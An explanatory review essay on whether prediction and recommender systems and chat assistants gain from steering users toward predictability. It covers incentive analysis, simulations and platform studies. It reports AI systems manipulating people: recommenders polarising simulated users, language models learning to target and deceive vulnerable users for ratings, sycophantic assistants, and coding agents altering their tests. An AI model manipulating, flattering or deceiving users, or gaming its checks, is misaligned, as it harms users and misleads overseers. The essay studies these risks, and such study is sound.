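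The measure captures how much a platform can change people's behaviour, but not the direction of the change. A platform could have great power over its users even if every change available to it made them less predictable. Hardt and colleagues do think platforms could steer users towards predictability. For example, a video site could reward people for making consistent videos, which would make it easier to predict who will watch them.

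### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) extends the argument to a machine that can predict almost anything. Its makers have trained it only to reduce its prediction error, and the characters disagree about what it will do. Demski has not endorsed any of the characters' views, but several match results above.

An intern worries that many different answers would come true if the machine gave them, as in the example of the newspaper and the bank, so the machine would somehow have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that training moves each output closer to what past observations show it should have been, and doesn't search for outputs with useful consequences. This process is retraining, and it might reach a self-fulfilling prophecy, cycle between predictions, or drift.

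An economist compares the predictor to a prediction market, in which many internal strategies compete and earn credit by being right when the others are wrong. Suppose one strategy gives an event a probability of 90% and the event happens. The strategy beats the rest of the market by only 0.03 bits if the others gave the event 88%, but by 0.85 bits if they gave it 50%. A strategy that could influence events would therefore do best to cause things that only it can foresee. This would make the world harder for everyone else to predict, which is almost the opposite of simplifying it. But the strategy would need some influence of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues found that when each trader carries little weight in a market, the market's forecasts stay close to self-fulfilling ones and the traders don't exploit their influence.

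John_Maxwell (2019) replied to the story in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, arguing that such a machine would probably treat itself as just another object in the world. It couldn't know its prediction before it had worked it out, so it would have no special reason to look for answers that would come true because it gave them. This is a reasonable account of how the machine might reason, but it leaves out selection. If people keep the versions whose published predictions come true, they may end up with one that finds self-fulfilling answers, even if it has no concept of itself. The learners in Krueger and colleagues' first test had no model of anything, yet population-based training still selected the ones that made their targets easier.

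Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, accepts that a machine without self-awareness could still produce such prophecies. The machine might have a rough model of itself as a box whose predictions usually come true. Demski gives an even simpler case, where a person often asks the machine what she will do and then tends to do it. The machine learns which patterns work best as suggestions, and her behaviour becomes more regular, though neither of them is trying to make her predictable.

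A summary of Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* describes a similar disagreement. Yudkowsky worries that systems trained to predict something, such as human preferences, will look for ways to make it easier to predict. Pope replies that training doesn't optimise them to do this over the long term. He is right about a system trained on a fixed data set, since its outputs can't change the answers it is trained to predict. His reply is weaker if developers collect new data after people have used the system, and weaker still if they choose between versions by how well each one performed over several months of use.

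### Language models

Language models start out in the first of these situations, because in the main stage of their training they predict the next piece of a text that already exists. Clichéd text might be easier to predict, but a model can't make an existing text more clichéd, and its guesses don't change the text it has to predict next. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is absent at this stage rather than hidden.

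Later stages of training can introduce an incentive to make the world easier to predict. Reinforcement learning over long tasks adds up rewards from many steps, so an early action that makes later steps easier gets credit for doing so. For example, an agent trained to run a project with a human colleague over several simulated weeks might learn to ask her for updates in a fixed format, which would probably help them both. It might also learn to discourage her from raising new problems, if that led to fewer surprises and a better score. Training would reward both habits because they make later steps easier. The incentive is no longer hidden, because the developers chose a method that rewards preparation, but they may not have considered every kind of preparation it rewards.

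Developers' choices can have a similar effect even when each training run is myopic. Suppose a company gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of users for a month and keeps whichever predicts its users' requests better by the end. The company may keep the version that modelled its users better, or the one whose users drifted into a few standard requests. Hardt and colleagues list this kind of A/B test among the ways a company can optimise for the population that its model creates. Repeating the test many times would resemble population-based training, with much longer intervals and far fewer learners.

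Researchers have published little direct evidence on whether large language models act on such incentives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2024 work by Pan and colleagues, which illustrates how feedback from the world can encourage generative models to game their rewards, with harmful side effects that accuracy tests don't detect. But gaming a reward need not make anything more predictable, as the coding agents that altered their tests showed. A closer test would give a language model a series of questions in which a slightly worse answer now makes later questions easier. As with the room-clearing robot, researchers could then compare a copy trained with credit for later effects to one trained without it.

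Research on performative prediction doesn't always treat steering as a fault. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models work well on the distribution they induce. By that standard, the restaurant forecaster that predicts 83% is the best of the three. Whether it should be allowed to close restaurants to improve its accuracy depends on what the forecasts are for, which the loss function doesn't specify.

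## Do recommender systems gain from more predictable users?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, usually to raise clicks, viewing time or sales. It can gain from more predictable users if they also click more and if its training gives it credit for changing them. Recommenders have learned to change simulated users in this way, but the researchers had designed those users so that changing them would increase the recommender's reward. On real platforms, how strong the incentive to change users is depends largely on how far ahead a system counts its rewards.

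### Russell's claim

The best-known version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argued that the way for a system to maximise clicks is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

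The claim has four parts, any of which could be false even if the others are true:

- More predictable users click more.
- A recommender can make users more predictable.
- Training finds this strategy.
- People with extreme views are more predictable.

More predictable users do not always click more. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. If a user clicks on a fifth of the best items the system can find for her, each outcome has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If her click rate rises to 50%, the system gets two and a half times as many clicks, but the entropy rises to one bit, the maximum. More clicks make her clicks more predictable only when the rate is above 50%. The news service in the previous section gained directly from predictability because it was trained to predict. A system that maximises clicks gains from a user who has a strong,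 steady liking for something it can supply.

Predictability is also only one reason a platform might favor some tastes over others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a platform may have more content for some preferences, and that strong preferences may produce more engagement than neutral ones. A video site with ten thousand football clips and forty about beekeeping has a reason to shift beekeeping viewers toward football, even if their tastes are already predictable.

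Any effect that a recommender has on people may be small and hard to separate from the noise of everyday behaviour, but this is less of an obstacle on a large platform. Suppose that a certain kind of post raises users' later click rate from 10% to 10.1%. By a standard rule of thumb, an experiment would need about 1.4 million users in each of two groups to detect this reliably, and the largest platforms have more than a billion. A stronger reason to doubt that a recommender would change people is that it could probably gain much more by learning what they already like.

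A user's clicks can also change without a preference shift, meaning a change in what the user wants. If a site shows a woman a woodworking channel and she then watches every episode, her clicks have become easier to predict. But she may have liked woodworking all along and not known about the channel. In that case, she would not be an example of what Russell describes, because the site would not have changed what she wants.

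The part of the claim about extreme views is the weakest. A devoted gardener may be just as predictable as a devoted extremist, and gardening videos are less likely to drive advertisers away. If the rest of the claim is right, a recommender will push people towards whichever strong tastes are easiest to create and serve, and these may have nothing to do with politics.

Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) makes a commercial version of the argument. Companies that sell predictions of people's behaviour compete on accuracy, which pushes them to collect more data, then more kinds of data, and finally to shape the behaviour itself, since a company can best predict what it has helped to bring about. Zuboff calls this pressure the prediction imperative. One of her examples is the game Pokémon Go, which sent players to businesses that had paid for the visits. In Zuboff's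 account, managers can see the benefit and plan for it, whereas Russell's concern is that a system may learn to change its users without anyone at the company intending it. Internal company documents could therefore support Zuboff's claim, but supporting Russell's requires evidence about what training rewards.

### A test for the incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a test that requires only a diagram of which variables affect which. The diagram has nodes for the system's decision, its utility (the score it maximises) and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram allows for an instrumental control incentive on a variable if a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility.

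In their example, a system chooses posts to maximise clicks:

```
posts ──→ influenced opinion ──→ clicks
posts ─────────────────────────→ clicks
```

The upper path goes through the user's opinion, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that opinion. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the system could influence it with posts that induce strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. The user's earlier opinion also affects clicks, and the system would benefit if it could choose that opinion too. But posts can't change what the user thought before seeing them, so no path runs from the decision through the earlier opinion.

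The formal definition behind the test isolates the effect that passes through one variable. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ exists in a given situation if some decision $d$ satisfies, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\,]$$

where both averages are for that situation. $U$ is the utility when the system acts normally, and $U_{X_d}$ is what the utility would be if everything else stayed the same but $X$ took the value that decision $d$ would have given it. For example, suppose the system is about to show a post that the user has a 30% chance of clicking on. If the same post reached her with the opinions that a different, angrier post would have given her, the chance would be 40%. The difference of ten percentage points comes entirely from her opinion.

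Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram has such a path if and only if the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers compatible with the diagram. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is or which change in users it favors, and a recommender might do better by making its users calmer. The path test also depends on drawing the arrows correctly. It concerns optimal policies, so in Krueger and colleagues' terms it can establish that an incentive may be present but not that training will reveal it.

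The test also suggests a remedy. The designers can score the system on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion, instead of on her real clicks:

```
posts ──→ influenced opinion
posts ──→ predicted clicks ←── model of original opinion
```

Posts may still change the user's opinion, but the change no longer affects the score. The system still scores higher by choosing posts that the user would have liked before it influenced her. For this to work, the model must predict what she would have clicked on then. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered individually.

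One weakness of the remedy is that the model goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons. A system that relied on her old preferences would keep showing her very little about it. Updating the model from her recent clicks would solve this, but those clicks may already reflect the system's influence, which would restore the path. Managers would also restore the path if they used the real clicks each version of the system got to choose between versions.

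### Users who reward steering

Carroll and colleagues tested whether a recommender would act on such an incentive. In their simulation, each user's preference and each item's content are directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when an item points the same way as the user's preference and −1 when it points the opposite way. Users start with preferences around 130°. They then tend to adopt preferences that they expect future recommendations to satisfy, so a recommender can move their preferences around the circle by changing what it shows them.

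Carroll and colleagues also made users' choices follow their preferences more closely in some parts of the circle than in others. The parameter that controls this has a local peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. In this simulated world, more predictable users are also more engaged. If users chose from an even mix of all content, their average engagement would be about 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°. With the circle divided into 36 directions, as it was in the simulation, the entropy of a user's choice would be about 4.9 bits at 80° and 3.7 bits at 270°.

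A recommender that used reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise long-run engagement moved users far from their original preferences and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender, trained only on the engagement from its next recommendation, moved them in the same direction but much less. When recommendations were random, users stayed more spread out and tended to drift towards the other peak.

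Engagement measured by a user's current preferences doesn't show whether a recommender has served those preferences or changed them. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored each chosen item by two other sets of preferences, which they treat as "safe". These are the preferences the user started with and the "natural" preferences she would have developed under random recommendations. A recommender scores badly on these two measures if people choose items that would not have appealed to them without its influence. The researchers also trained versions of both recommenders to maximise the sum of all three measures, which penalises shifts away from the safe preferences.

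| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users chose had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, the same method produced a system that served both sets of safe preferences well. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a slight loss, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

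A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. Its estimates ranked the penalised and unpenalised RL systems correctly but overestimated the unpenalised system's sum, at 8.91 instead of 6.33. An auditor who relied on a model like this would notice the problem but underestimate it. The method also required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, although it still performed well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

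The simulation's assumptions imply that a profitable, predictable region exists and that users are willing to move there. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that real settings may not have this property. The RL system learned, without being programmed to, that it could get more engagement by moving users, and it moved them much more than the myopic system did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find this strategy where it exists, but it can't show whether real people have regions like these.

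Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated something closer to Russell's political example. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender influencing users' opinions to increase their later engagement. Their recommender shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each right-wing article she sees multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Left-wing articles likewise raise right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing ones. They based this rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

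The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested a left-wing user's reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them. Then it switched to left-wing articles, which she did click on. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and it used the same stages on four kinds of user that it had not encountered in training.

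A simplified calculation shows why this works. Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the recommender already knows that the user is on the left. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. If it started with seven right-wing articles, it would get only 0.7 clicks from them, but her chance of clicking on left-wing articles would reach the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, would then bring about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. In a session of only five articles, starting with even one right-wing article would lower the total from 2 clicks to 1.86. As with the break-even rule for simplification, the early loss of clicks is worthwhile only if enough of the session remains to make up for it.

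This simulation tests only part of Russell's claim, because it assumes that opposing articles polarise people and that polarised people click more. The simulated centrist can't be polarised, so the recommender just showed him centrist articles. The simulation could therefore show a recommender making left-wing and right-wing users, including moderate ones, more partisan, but it couldn't show one drawing people away from the centre. The recommender's gain also came more from extra clicks than from greater predictability. When a strong left user's click rate rises from 40% to 75%, the entropy of each outcome falls only from 0.97 to 0.81 bits, and when a moderate user's rate rises from 30% to 50%, the entropy increases.

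Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their system to a simple alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The alternative earned about as much reward. They take this as a further reason for concern, because repeated training runs still led to the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But about a third of the random articles came from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarised people by accident. A fairer comparison would be with a system that learns what a user likes without showing her many articles she dislikes.

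They do provide a useful standard for deciding whether a recommender exploits its influence. By this standard, a recommender does so if its choices differ, in at least one situation, from those it would have learned in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. Researchers can simulate both worlds, but they can't turn off the effects of recommendations on real people. Outside a simulation, they would have to infer from data what a world without those effects would be like.

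### How far ahead platforms look

Russell's argument applies most directly to systems that account for the later effects of each recommendation. Platforms' publications show that some systems do this, though over very different time spans.

The code that X released in January 2026 for its main feed has a short time horizon. It predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to or repost each candidate post, among other actions, and ranks the posts by a weighted sum of these probabilities. The score does not directly represent what the user will want next month. However, one of the predicted actions is following the post's author, which affects what the user will see for a long time afterwards. A system that scores only immediate actions can therefore still favour posts with a lasting influence on users, if one of those actions is a good predictor of that influence.

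*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) reports live experiments on YouTube with a reinforcement-learning recommender that added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough for the system to be rewarded for showing a video that makes someone want to watch the next one, but it would get almost no reward for changing that person's politics over a year. Facebook's *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement-learning system that decides whether to send people notifications.

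Other systems optimise for outcomes days or months ahead. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, rewards a recommender for shortening the gaps between a user's visits. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) present a podcast recommender at Spotify in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. It optimises listening habits that develop over months, in contrast to the optimisation of short-term measures, which they call a pervasive industry practice.

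So training could reveal the incentive in at least some deployed systems. A podcast recommender that is rewarded for months of listening has an incentive to suggest shows that become habits, and a listener with a habit, which she may welcome, is more predictable. But these publications report that people used the services more, which could be because the systems found better matches for existing tastes, changed people's tastes, or both. Ashton and Franklin (2022) note in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that when a system keeps learning, it becomes difficult to tell whether it has learned about its users, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

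### What short horizons leave in place

The simplest remedy is to keep recommenders myopic, so that they aren't rewarded for changing their users. Carroll and colleagues' myopic system changed its users much less than the RL system did, but it still pushed them in the same direction, so a system can change people even if it treats their preferences as fixed.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a case like this mathematically in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*. Their recommender is a contextual bandit, which learns from a user's rating after each recommendation. It assumes that her tastes never change and that any variation in her ratings is noise. If her tastes were fixed, it would eventually learn them exactly, at least when there are as many kinds of item as dimensions of taste. But in their model each recommendation pulls her tastes slightly towards the recommended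 item, so the recommender changes the tastes it is learning.

The model is simple enough to solve for a site with two opposite kinds of item. Let the user's taste $\psi$ be a number between −1, for someone who likes only the first kind, and 1, for someone who likes only the second. A setting $a$ determines how strongly the recommender favours items that it thinks she prefers. In Lankireddy and colleagues' equations, her taste can come to rest only where

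$$\psi = \tanh(a\psi)$$

The function $\tanh$ turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If $a$ is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so the user ends up with balanced tastes and sees equal amounts of both kinds. Above 1, the balance becomes unstable, so small deviations from it grow, and two new solutions appear, one on each side of zero. At $a = 1.2$, the user's taste settles near 0.66 or −0.66, and about 83% of what she sees is of one kind. At $a = 2$, this rises to 98%. A user who starts out neutral will end up on one side or the other by chance.

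This agrees with Lankireddy and colleagues' general finding that recommenders can polarise people's preferences when they rely more on what they have already learned and explore less. Their model assumes that people are drawn towards what is recommended to them. The result could be different if people grew tired of seeing the same thing. The model also assumes that tastes become steadily harder to change, and they justify this assumption with research on how preferences form.

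The loss of variety here is a by-product of how the system learns. The algorithm doesn't estimate or take into account how a recommendation will affect later tastes. Even so, the user's ratings improve as her tastes narrow. In the two-item case with $a = 2$, her average rating rises from zero at the balanced point to about 0.92. A company that compared different values of $a$ by their long-run ratings would therefore tend to choose a high one. The company could thus end up selecting for a side effect of the algorithm, much as population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments selected for shifts that no individual learner was optimizing for.

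### Which changes would users endorse?

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to build a recommender that plans ahead without planning to change people. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, such as the user's opinions, and trains the system to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through that part.

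Suppose one series of posts would get 10 clicks from a user with her current opinions, and would also change her opinions in a way that brings 6 more clicks later. Another series would get 12 clicks and leave her opinions alone. An ordinary system that maximizes long-run clicks would choose the first series, for a total of 16. A system with a path-specific objective doesn't count the 6 clicks that come from her changed opinions, so it would choose the second series, which gets 12 clicks rather than 10.

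But the objective only removes the benefit of changing her. If the first series got 13 clicks from the user as she is now, the system would still choose it, despite the effect on her opinions. Carroll and colleagues similarly criticize both myopic systems and path-specific objectives, because systems that can't reason about manipulation may still influence users in systematically undesirable ways. Their proposed penalty applies to shifts whether or not the system gains from them, but it also penalizes harmless changes. If random recommendations would never have led a listener to opera, the penalty would discourage a system from helping her discover it.

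Ashton and Franklin object that none of these remedies can separate welcome changes in preferences from unwelcome ones. Whether a change is welcome depends on what people want to want, which they call meta-preferences. A person may enjoy a film and wish that he didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and he would be grateful to a recommender that gradually got him to like them. People also care how their preferences change. They generally approve of changes that come from their own learning and experience, but not of changes that someone else makes without their permission.

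They think causal analysis alone can't settle which changes are acceptable. This is a serious problem for the penalty, which depends on classifying every shift as safe or suspect. Carroll and colleagues chose random recommendations as their natural baseline for practical reasons, and Ashton and Franklin find the idea promising but its execution lacking. The objection applies less to path-specific objectives, because they leave people free to change and only stop the system from benefiting from the change. But they would give a system no reason to help the mushroom-hater, since any benefit to the system would come through his changed tastes.

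Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users about changes to their preferences. A system could warn people before showing them something likely to change their preferences, much as film classification warns viewers about a film's content. It could also tell a user that she seems to like 1970s musicals and let her reply that this was a passing mood. They acknowledge that a system might change users' meta-preferences first and then get consent for everything else. They consider meta-preferences more stable than ordinary preferences, so changing them may be harder, but how much harder is an open question. Asking for consent also requires a system to predict how each item will change each user, and a system that can do this is better equipped to manipulate them.

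### Chat assistants trained on user feedback

Chat assistants raise the same problem when developers train them on their users' reactions. A thumbs-up is the equivalent of a click, and an assistant can influence someone through a whole conversation instead of by choosing which posts to show.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The few users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

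Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied the incentive under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a few dozen ordinary conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

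As in the recommender simulations, the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, including which ones would reward manipulation. Studies with real people suggest that it is plausible for users to reward it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead her to act against them. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users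 rated conversations higher when the potential for such harm was greater.

These results support Russell's claim that training on approval can reward a system for influencing people, but they give much less support to the idea that it rewards making people predictable. An assistant can flatter users by agreeing with what they already think, without changing what they will ask next. Flattery could make users more predictable if it led them to stop reconsidering their views, but the studies measured approval, attitudes and the risk of harm rather than predictability.

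The time horizon of the reward matters here too. A rating given straight after an answer rewards the assistant for pleasing the user now. If a developer instead rewarded an assistant for how often people came back over several months, training could also teach it to encourage habits that make users easier to please, such as asking the same few kinds of question. To test this, researchers could again compare copies trained with and without credit for later effects, this time measuring how well an independent model predicts what each copy's users ask next. If the users of the copy trained with credit became easier to predict, and its ratings rose for that reason, it would be gaining from their predictability.

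## Have users become more predictable or more alike?

Nobody seems to have shown that recommender systems have made real people more predictable. Researchers have mostly measured how varied people's choices are, or how closely people resemble one another, and a change in either is weak evidence about predictability. The results are mixed, and in most of the studies something other than the recommender could explain the change.

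### Three measurements

Suppose Ana and Ben listen to jazz, rock, folk and opera. We can measure how predictable Ana is by giving a good model her listening history and calculating its average surprise at the genre of her next song. The entropy of her mix of genres, which ignores the order in which she plays them, measures how varied her choices are. The overlap between her mix and Ben's measures how alike the two listeners are.

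| Listening pattern | Surprise per song | Variety of each listener | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana picks jazz or rock at random, Ben picks folk or opera | 1 bit | 1 bit | None |
| Both play all four genres in a fixed rotation | 0 bits | 2 bits | Complete |
| Both pick from all four genres at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | Complete |
| Ana plays only jazz, Ben plays only opera | 0 bits | 0 bits | None |

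If Ana and Ben switch from the first pattern to the fixed rotation, they become more varied, more alike and perfectly predictable. If they instead pick from all four genres at random, their variety and overlap rise just as much, but they become harder to predict. If each settles on a single genre, they become perfectly predictable without becoming more alike.

Someone with narrow tastes must be fairly predictable, at least by genre, because a good model's average surprise can't be higher than the entropy of the mix of genres. But someone with broad tastes may be just as predictable, as the fixed rotation shows. So falling variety is some evidence that people have become more predictable, but rising variety is hardly any evidence against this.

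A platform's totals can hide these differences. In each of the first three patterns, every genre gets a quarter of all listening, even though the overlap between the two listeners ranges from none to complete.

Russell claims that recommenders gain by making users more predictable. This could be true even if people's choices were becoming less alike.

### Is it harder to change one's tastes?

One sign of a recommender holding on to predictable users would be that people find it harder to leave a favourite genre. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for this in about 51 million ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how much a user has to do before her ratings reveal that her tastes have changed. It works as follows:

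1. For each period, add up the user's star ratings, weighted by how well each book fits a category such as thrillers.
2. Draw a band around the recent average of this score, two standard deviations wide on each side.
3. If the score goes from above the band to below it, count this as a change of preference.
4. Add up the scores that fell inside the band on the way down. The total is the barrier.

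Suppose a reader's band for thrillers stays at 8 to 12, and her scores are 14, 10, 11, 9 and 6. Her barrier is 10 + 11 + 9 = 30. If her scores had been just 14, 10 and 6, the barrier would have been 10.

Rystrøm found 84,806 such changes among just over 50,000 users. After he adjusted for how many books people rated, and for differences between users and between categories, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years.

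Zuboff's prediction imperative would lead us to expect this, but the sample is very unusual. Rystrøm considered only people with more than 20 ratings, about 350,000 out of 15 million, and only about one in seven of them had changed preferences by his definition. He warns that the result can't be extended to Amazon's customers in general. The measure also leaves out the people who matter most to the theory. If Amazon's recommendations had kept a reader on thrillers, she would never have left the genre, so she would have no barrier to measure.

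Ratings are also a poor substitute for the recommender's full data, which includes browsing and purchases. The early years have few observations, so the long-run trend is less certain. The study also has no comparison group of readers who bought books without recommendations, so other changes over those 20 years could have raised the barrier. Rystrøm accepts that he has no "smoking gun". Readers who take longer to give up thrillers are probably easier to predict in the meantime, but he didn't test this.

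### Have people's choices narrowed?

The largest study of variety covers more than 100 million Spotify subscribers, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019. For Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, counting genres or songs was too crude, because someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often would seem as varied as someone who alternates between funk and Gregorian chant. They gave each song a position in a 40-dimensional space, based on which songs people put in the same playlists. A listener's score is then

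$$GS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos(s_k,\mu)$$

where $s_k$ is the position of the $k$th song played, $\mu$ is the average position of all $n$ plays, and the cosine measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A score near 1 means that everything the person plays is similar, and lower scores mean more variety.

Anderson and colleagues calculated this score twice for each person, once for songs the person had searched for or played from playlists made by users, and once for songs Spotify had chosen for them. For the vast majority, the songs Spotify had chosen were less varied. People whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 also moved towards their own collections and away from Spotify's selections.

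This doesn't establish that recommendations narrow people's tastes. Someone may turn on an automatic radio station because she wants more of the same, and search for songs herself when she wants a change. Some of the songs that Spotify chose also came from playlists curated by editors, so the difference isn't due to algorithms alone. Anderson and colleagues leave open what causes it.

Their commercial results fit Russell's claim less well, because varied listeners were worth more to Spotify. Among the least active subscribers, the narrowest listeners left within a year at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, compared with 5 points above for the most varied. Among the most active users of the free service, the most varied listeners subscribed at a rate 38 points above average, compared with 3 points above for the narrowest. Both gaps may exist only because keen music lovers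 have broad tastes and are more willing to pay for music. But if variety makes people stay, a recommender rewarded for months of listening could increase its reward by broadening its users' tastes.

A recommender rewarded for the next few minutes might instead have a reason to narrow its users' tastes. In a randomised experiment, Anderson and colleagues found that the relevance of recommendations mattered much more to listeners with narrow tastes than to those with varied tastes. So we can't assume that a longer horizon always favours narrower users, although a listener with broad tastes may still be predictable.

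Results were different on MovieLens, a smaller, non-commercial film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Rystrøm describes a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that its users saw slightly less varied films over time. The decrease was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for people who didn't, so something other than the recommendations was probably narrowing their choices.

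Twitter users came to retweet congressional tweets on a wider mix of topics. Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, followed 18,076 people who were active every year from 2014 to 2018. They sorted the congressional tweets these people retweeted into 21 topics, such as health and defence, and calculated the entropy of each person's mix, a measure of its variety. The average rose from 1.21 bits in 2014 to 1.89 in 2017 and stayed there in 2018. People also became more similar in how varied their retweets were until 2017, then slightly less similar.

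Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, which was also a presidential election year. Retweets per person rose too, from 13 in 2014 to 43 in 2018. Wang and Chang acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes.

The increase in retweeting is a serious problem, because the entropy of a small sample is usually too low. Someone who retweets once has an entropy of zero, whatever her interests are. Wang and Chang's own approximation, converted to bits, is

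$$\text{measured entropy} \approx \text{true entropy} - \frac{K-1}{2n\ln 2}$$

for $K$ topics and $n$ retweets. With 21 topics, the shortfall is about 1.11 bits for 13 retweets and 0.34 bits for 43. If people's interests had stayed exactly the same, the extra retweets would therefore have raised the measured entropy by about 0.77 bits, which is more than the rise that Wang and Chang found. The approximation is rough for samples this small, and people differ widely in how much they retweet, so the true effect may be smaller. But the study can't show that people's interests became broader. To find out, researchers could draw the same number of retweets from each person in each year and compare only those.

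### What recommendations cause

An experiment can separate the effect of a recommendation from other influences. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports one, again on MovieLens. For each user, the experiment took the 750 unseen films that the site expected them to like most and split these at random into three sets of 250 with closely matched predicted ratings. The site could recommend films from only one set. Films from the second set appeared only in surveys, which asked users how good they expected each film to be. Films from the third appeared in neither recommendations nor surveys.

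Over six months, the 1,006 users in the main analysis watched about 1.2% of the films that were neither in the surveys nor in the recommended set, about 1.4% of those that appeared only in surveys, and about 3% of those in the recommended set. Reminding people that a film exists therefore explains only a small part of the effect of recommendations. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction.

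This is good evidence that a recommender can influence both choices and beliefs, but it doesn't show that users became more predictable. A rise from 1.2% to 3% makes it harder to predict whether someone will watch a particular film, as does any rise in a click rate that stays below 50%. People's expectations may also have changed because they learned from accurate predictions on the site. Because everyone in the study received recommendations, Aridor and colleagues could compare films that were recommended with films that weren't, but not people who had a recommender with people who didn't.

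The participants weren't typical either. They had all rated more than 100 films, and only about a third of the people invited agreed to take part. Aridor and colleagues also relied on what people reported watching. The site was non-commercial, so it had no reason to steer people towards profitable films. A commercial site could influence people more, or less if they trust it less.

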